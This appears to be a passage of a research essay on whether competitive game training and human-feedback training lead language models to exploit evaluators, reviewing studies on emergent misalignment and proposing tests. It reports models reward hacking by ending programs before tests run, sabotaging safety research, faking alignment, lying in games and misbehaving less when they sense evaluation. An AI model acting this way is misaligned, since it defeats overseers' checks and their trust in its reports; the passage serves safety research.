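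The likely interaction depends on whether each kind of training makes a model more willing to exploit evaluators or more skilled at it. If both mainly make it more willing, their effects will probably add up or overlap. Competition is more likely to amplify the risk if it teaches a skill that human-feedback training doesn't teach. The evidence that such a skill transfers is weak so far, since the deception that He and colleagues' model learned through competition didn't work on a new opponent. The evidence that dispositions can spread is better, but it comes from training unrelated to games.

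Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

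In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread after reinforcement learning. They trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that it could pass by cheating (reward hacking), for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The researchers had told the model about the cheats, either in its prompt or through invented documents. Once it had learned to use them, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and faked agreement with its training.

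When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated, but broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. They think this technique, called inoculation prompting, works by breaking a link the model learned from ordinary text between cheating and being malicious in general. Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

Later attempts to repeat these results had mixed success. Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread and the benefit of inoculation with Llama 3.3 70B. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with four other open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models readily learned to cheat but became broadly misaligned only in some runs, and inoculation had no clear benefit. Training on misconduct can therefore change a model's behavior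 elsewhere, but not reliably.

### Deception that the rules allow

In the game Werewolf, the werewolves have to lie to the villagers, and every player knows that some of the others will lie. This is closer to a control experiment by Betley and colleagues than to secretly putting a security hole in a customer's program. In the control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but for users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned. By analogy, a model that learns to bluff at poker may learn nothing about how to treat the people who oversee it.

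Results from Jose and Stastny help explain why this analogy might hold for some kinds of competition and not for others. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Llama then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat under prompts that didn't give it permission, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't read the documents.

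A second set of documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and learning to cheat, Llama did reason about ethics that way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that their documents could create a new association but could not override the existing one between cheating and malice.

Ordinary writing about poker treats bluffing as fair play, so a model trained to bluff probably has no such link to override. But people generally consider it dishonest to invent a rival quote to deceive a supplier, even in business. If this explanation is right, the effects of training in realistic business negotiations are more likely to spread than those of training in parlour games. The dishonesty that Anthropic linked to training in business skills and against adversarial agents fits this pattern, although Anthropic hasn't said what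 that training rewarded.

Permitting misconduct during training can also leave it in place for situations that resemble the training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly every time when the prompt was present and almost never when it was absent. This result is reassuring only if nothing in later use resembles the prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a form of permission similar to the rules of a game. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer incorrectly on purpose "as if playing a game". When they used the same instruction with unrelated questions, 18.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. They also retested the legitimate requests for insecure code using GPT-4.1, which then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt mentioned preparing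 materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, even instructions with the opposite meaning brought the unwanted behaviour back.

A model trained on games could likewise behave well in ordinary conversation and badly in a negotiation or a security exercise. The effect would probably be weaker than in the trivia experiment, where the model imitated another model's bare answers, because competitive training normally uses the model's own output and often includes its reasoning. When the training examples included the reasoning behind the answers, the misaligned share fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, the share fell from 21.6% to 11.6%.

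Models also lie in games without being told that they may. In the strategy game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of agents' announcements about what they would do next were false without permission to lie, and 65% were false with explicit permission. The increase came from instructions, not training, but it shows a difficulty for developers. If they say nothing about lying, training may reward lies that the model has no permission to tell, and if they allow it, the model may tell more lies for training to reward.

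Rewarding falsehoods does not always make a model dishonest in general. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) asked a Qwen model to guess the gender of bloggers from their writing, then trained copies of it on either its correct or its incorrect guesses. Both kinds of training had nearly the same effect on honesty elsewhere. A stricter version used persuasive wrong answers to questions where the model's internal activity usually indicated the right one. Dishonesty still spread only weakly, and telling the model to play a deceiver had no consistent effect.

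Africa and Pfau suggest that a general habit of deception may require rewards tied to outcomes, private information that the model can use over time, and repeated success at concealing that information. Hidden-role games provide all three. But the suggestion is a guess about why the effects of their own training did not generalize, and they did not test it.

The 2026 experiments closest to the question each leave part of it open. *Evolving Deception* compares agents permitted to deceive with agents given no instruction about deception, but did not change their weights. He et al. did change the weights, but every game they used allowed deception. A better test would train three copies of a model on the same game. One would be told that all the players had agreed to allow lying, another to stay honest even though lying wins, and the third would be told nothing. If only the second copy became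 worse at reporting its own mistakes to an overseer, the model would be carrying over rule-breaking from the game, and ordinary bluffing would be much less of a concern.

### A baseline that changes

The amount of human-feedback training also varies between models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with verifiable rewards. The developers chose these over human feedback because a program could check every task and they didn't want a reward model's errors to dominate the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work.

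Other developers still train against a reward model. In the openly published recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), this training comes last, after the model has learned to work as a search agent, and uses 75,815 conversational prompts. These sources describe particular models and common practice, but not the mixture of training the leading companies use.

A move away from human feedback would weaken the claim that models have already learned to exploit evaluators by the time they compete. But its effect on the marginal risk of competition depends on how the two kinds of training interact. In the invented example, competition adds 5 points of risk without human-feedback training. With it, competition adds 2 points if the two kinds of training overlap and 20 if they amplify each other, so removing human-feedback training would raise the marginal risk in the first case and lower it in the second.

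Training without human feedback isn't necessarily safer, either. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to cheat on tests that a program scored. If developers replace human feedback with tests that a model can cheat on, the version trained with neither human feedback nor competition may start well above 5%.

The order of training could matter too. *What Broke & Why* explains that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior a model already tries. If a model trains on competitive games first, it may already be using misleading tactics when human-feedback training begins, and evaluators will reward the ones they fail to notice. If it trains on games last, evaluators are no longer scoring its answers, so they can neither reward nor correct such tactics.

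Putting human-feedback training last can also hide misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model human-feedback safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in similar chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* could leave a similar gap, because its developers left out agent tasks that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

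Dubiński and colleagues had more success with later training. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. Even when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, only 0.41% of the answers were misaligned. The order of training could matter a great deal or very little, so researchers would need to compare two versions of the model, one given competitive training before human-feedback training and one given them in the reverse order.

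### What to measure

A count of misconduct can't distinguish a skill from a disposition, so each version of the model needs two tests.

One test would measure how accurately the model predicts evaluators. Researchers would show the model finished pieces of work, tell it whether the evaluator has read the full record or only a summary, and ask for the probability that the evaluator will approve each one. Suppose evaluators approve 20% of failed work when they have read the record and 80% when they have read only the summary, and researchers use each condition half the time. On failed work, a model that ignores what the evaluator has read can do no better than answer 50% every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A model that takes it into account can answer 20% in the first condition and 80% in the second, which reduces the error to 0.16.

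The other test would measure how often the model exploits an evaluator known to be wrong. Jose and Stastny's coding tasks partly do this already. The tests for all 103 problems contain errors, so a model can pass them only by cheating or by writing a program that doesn't do what the problem asks.

Researchers could do the same with a human evaluator by giving the evaluator an answer key with a few errors and letting the model see it. They would tell the model that the user wants the true answer. To account for honest mistakes, they would also ask it the same questions with a correct key. If the model gave the faulty key's wrong answers 30% of the time with that key and only 10% of the time with the correct one, it would be exploiting the evaluator's error on about 20% of the questions.

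Together, the two tests could show how competitive training affects a model. If prediction improved but exploitation didn't increase, the model would have gained a skill without using it against evaluators. If exploitation increased but prediction didn't improve, a disposition or a simple habit would be a more likely cause than skill. If competitive training teaches the skill and human-feedback training directs it at evaluators, prediction should improve in every version with competitive training, but exploitation should rise sharply only in the versions that also had human-feedback training.

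Both tests should use evaluators that played no part in training, because a model might have learned only the habits of the training evaluators. Some tasks should resemble the training games, to catch misconduct that ordinary prompts don't bring out. The researchers should also avoid making it obvious that the model is being tested. In a small trial by Golechha and colleagues, prompts suggesting that a misaligned model was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than prompts asking it to behave well.
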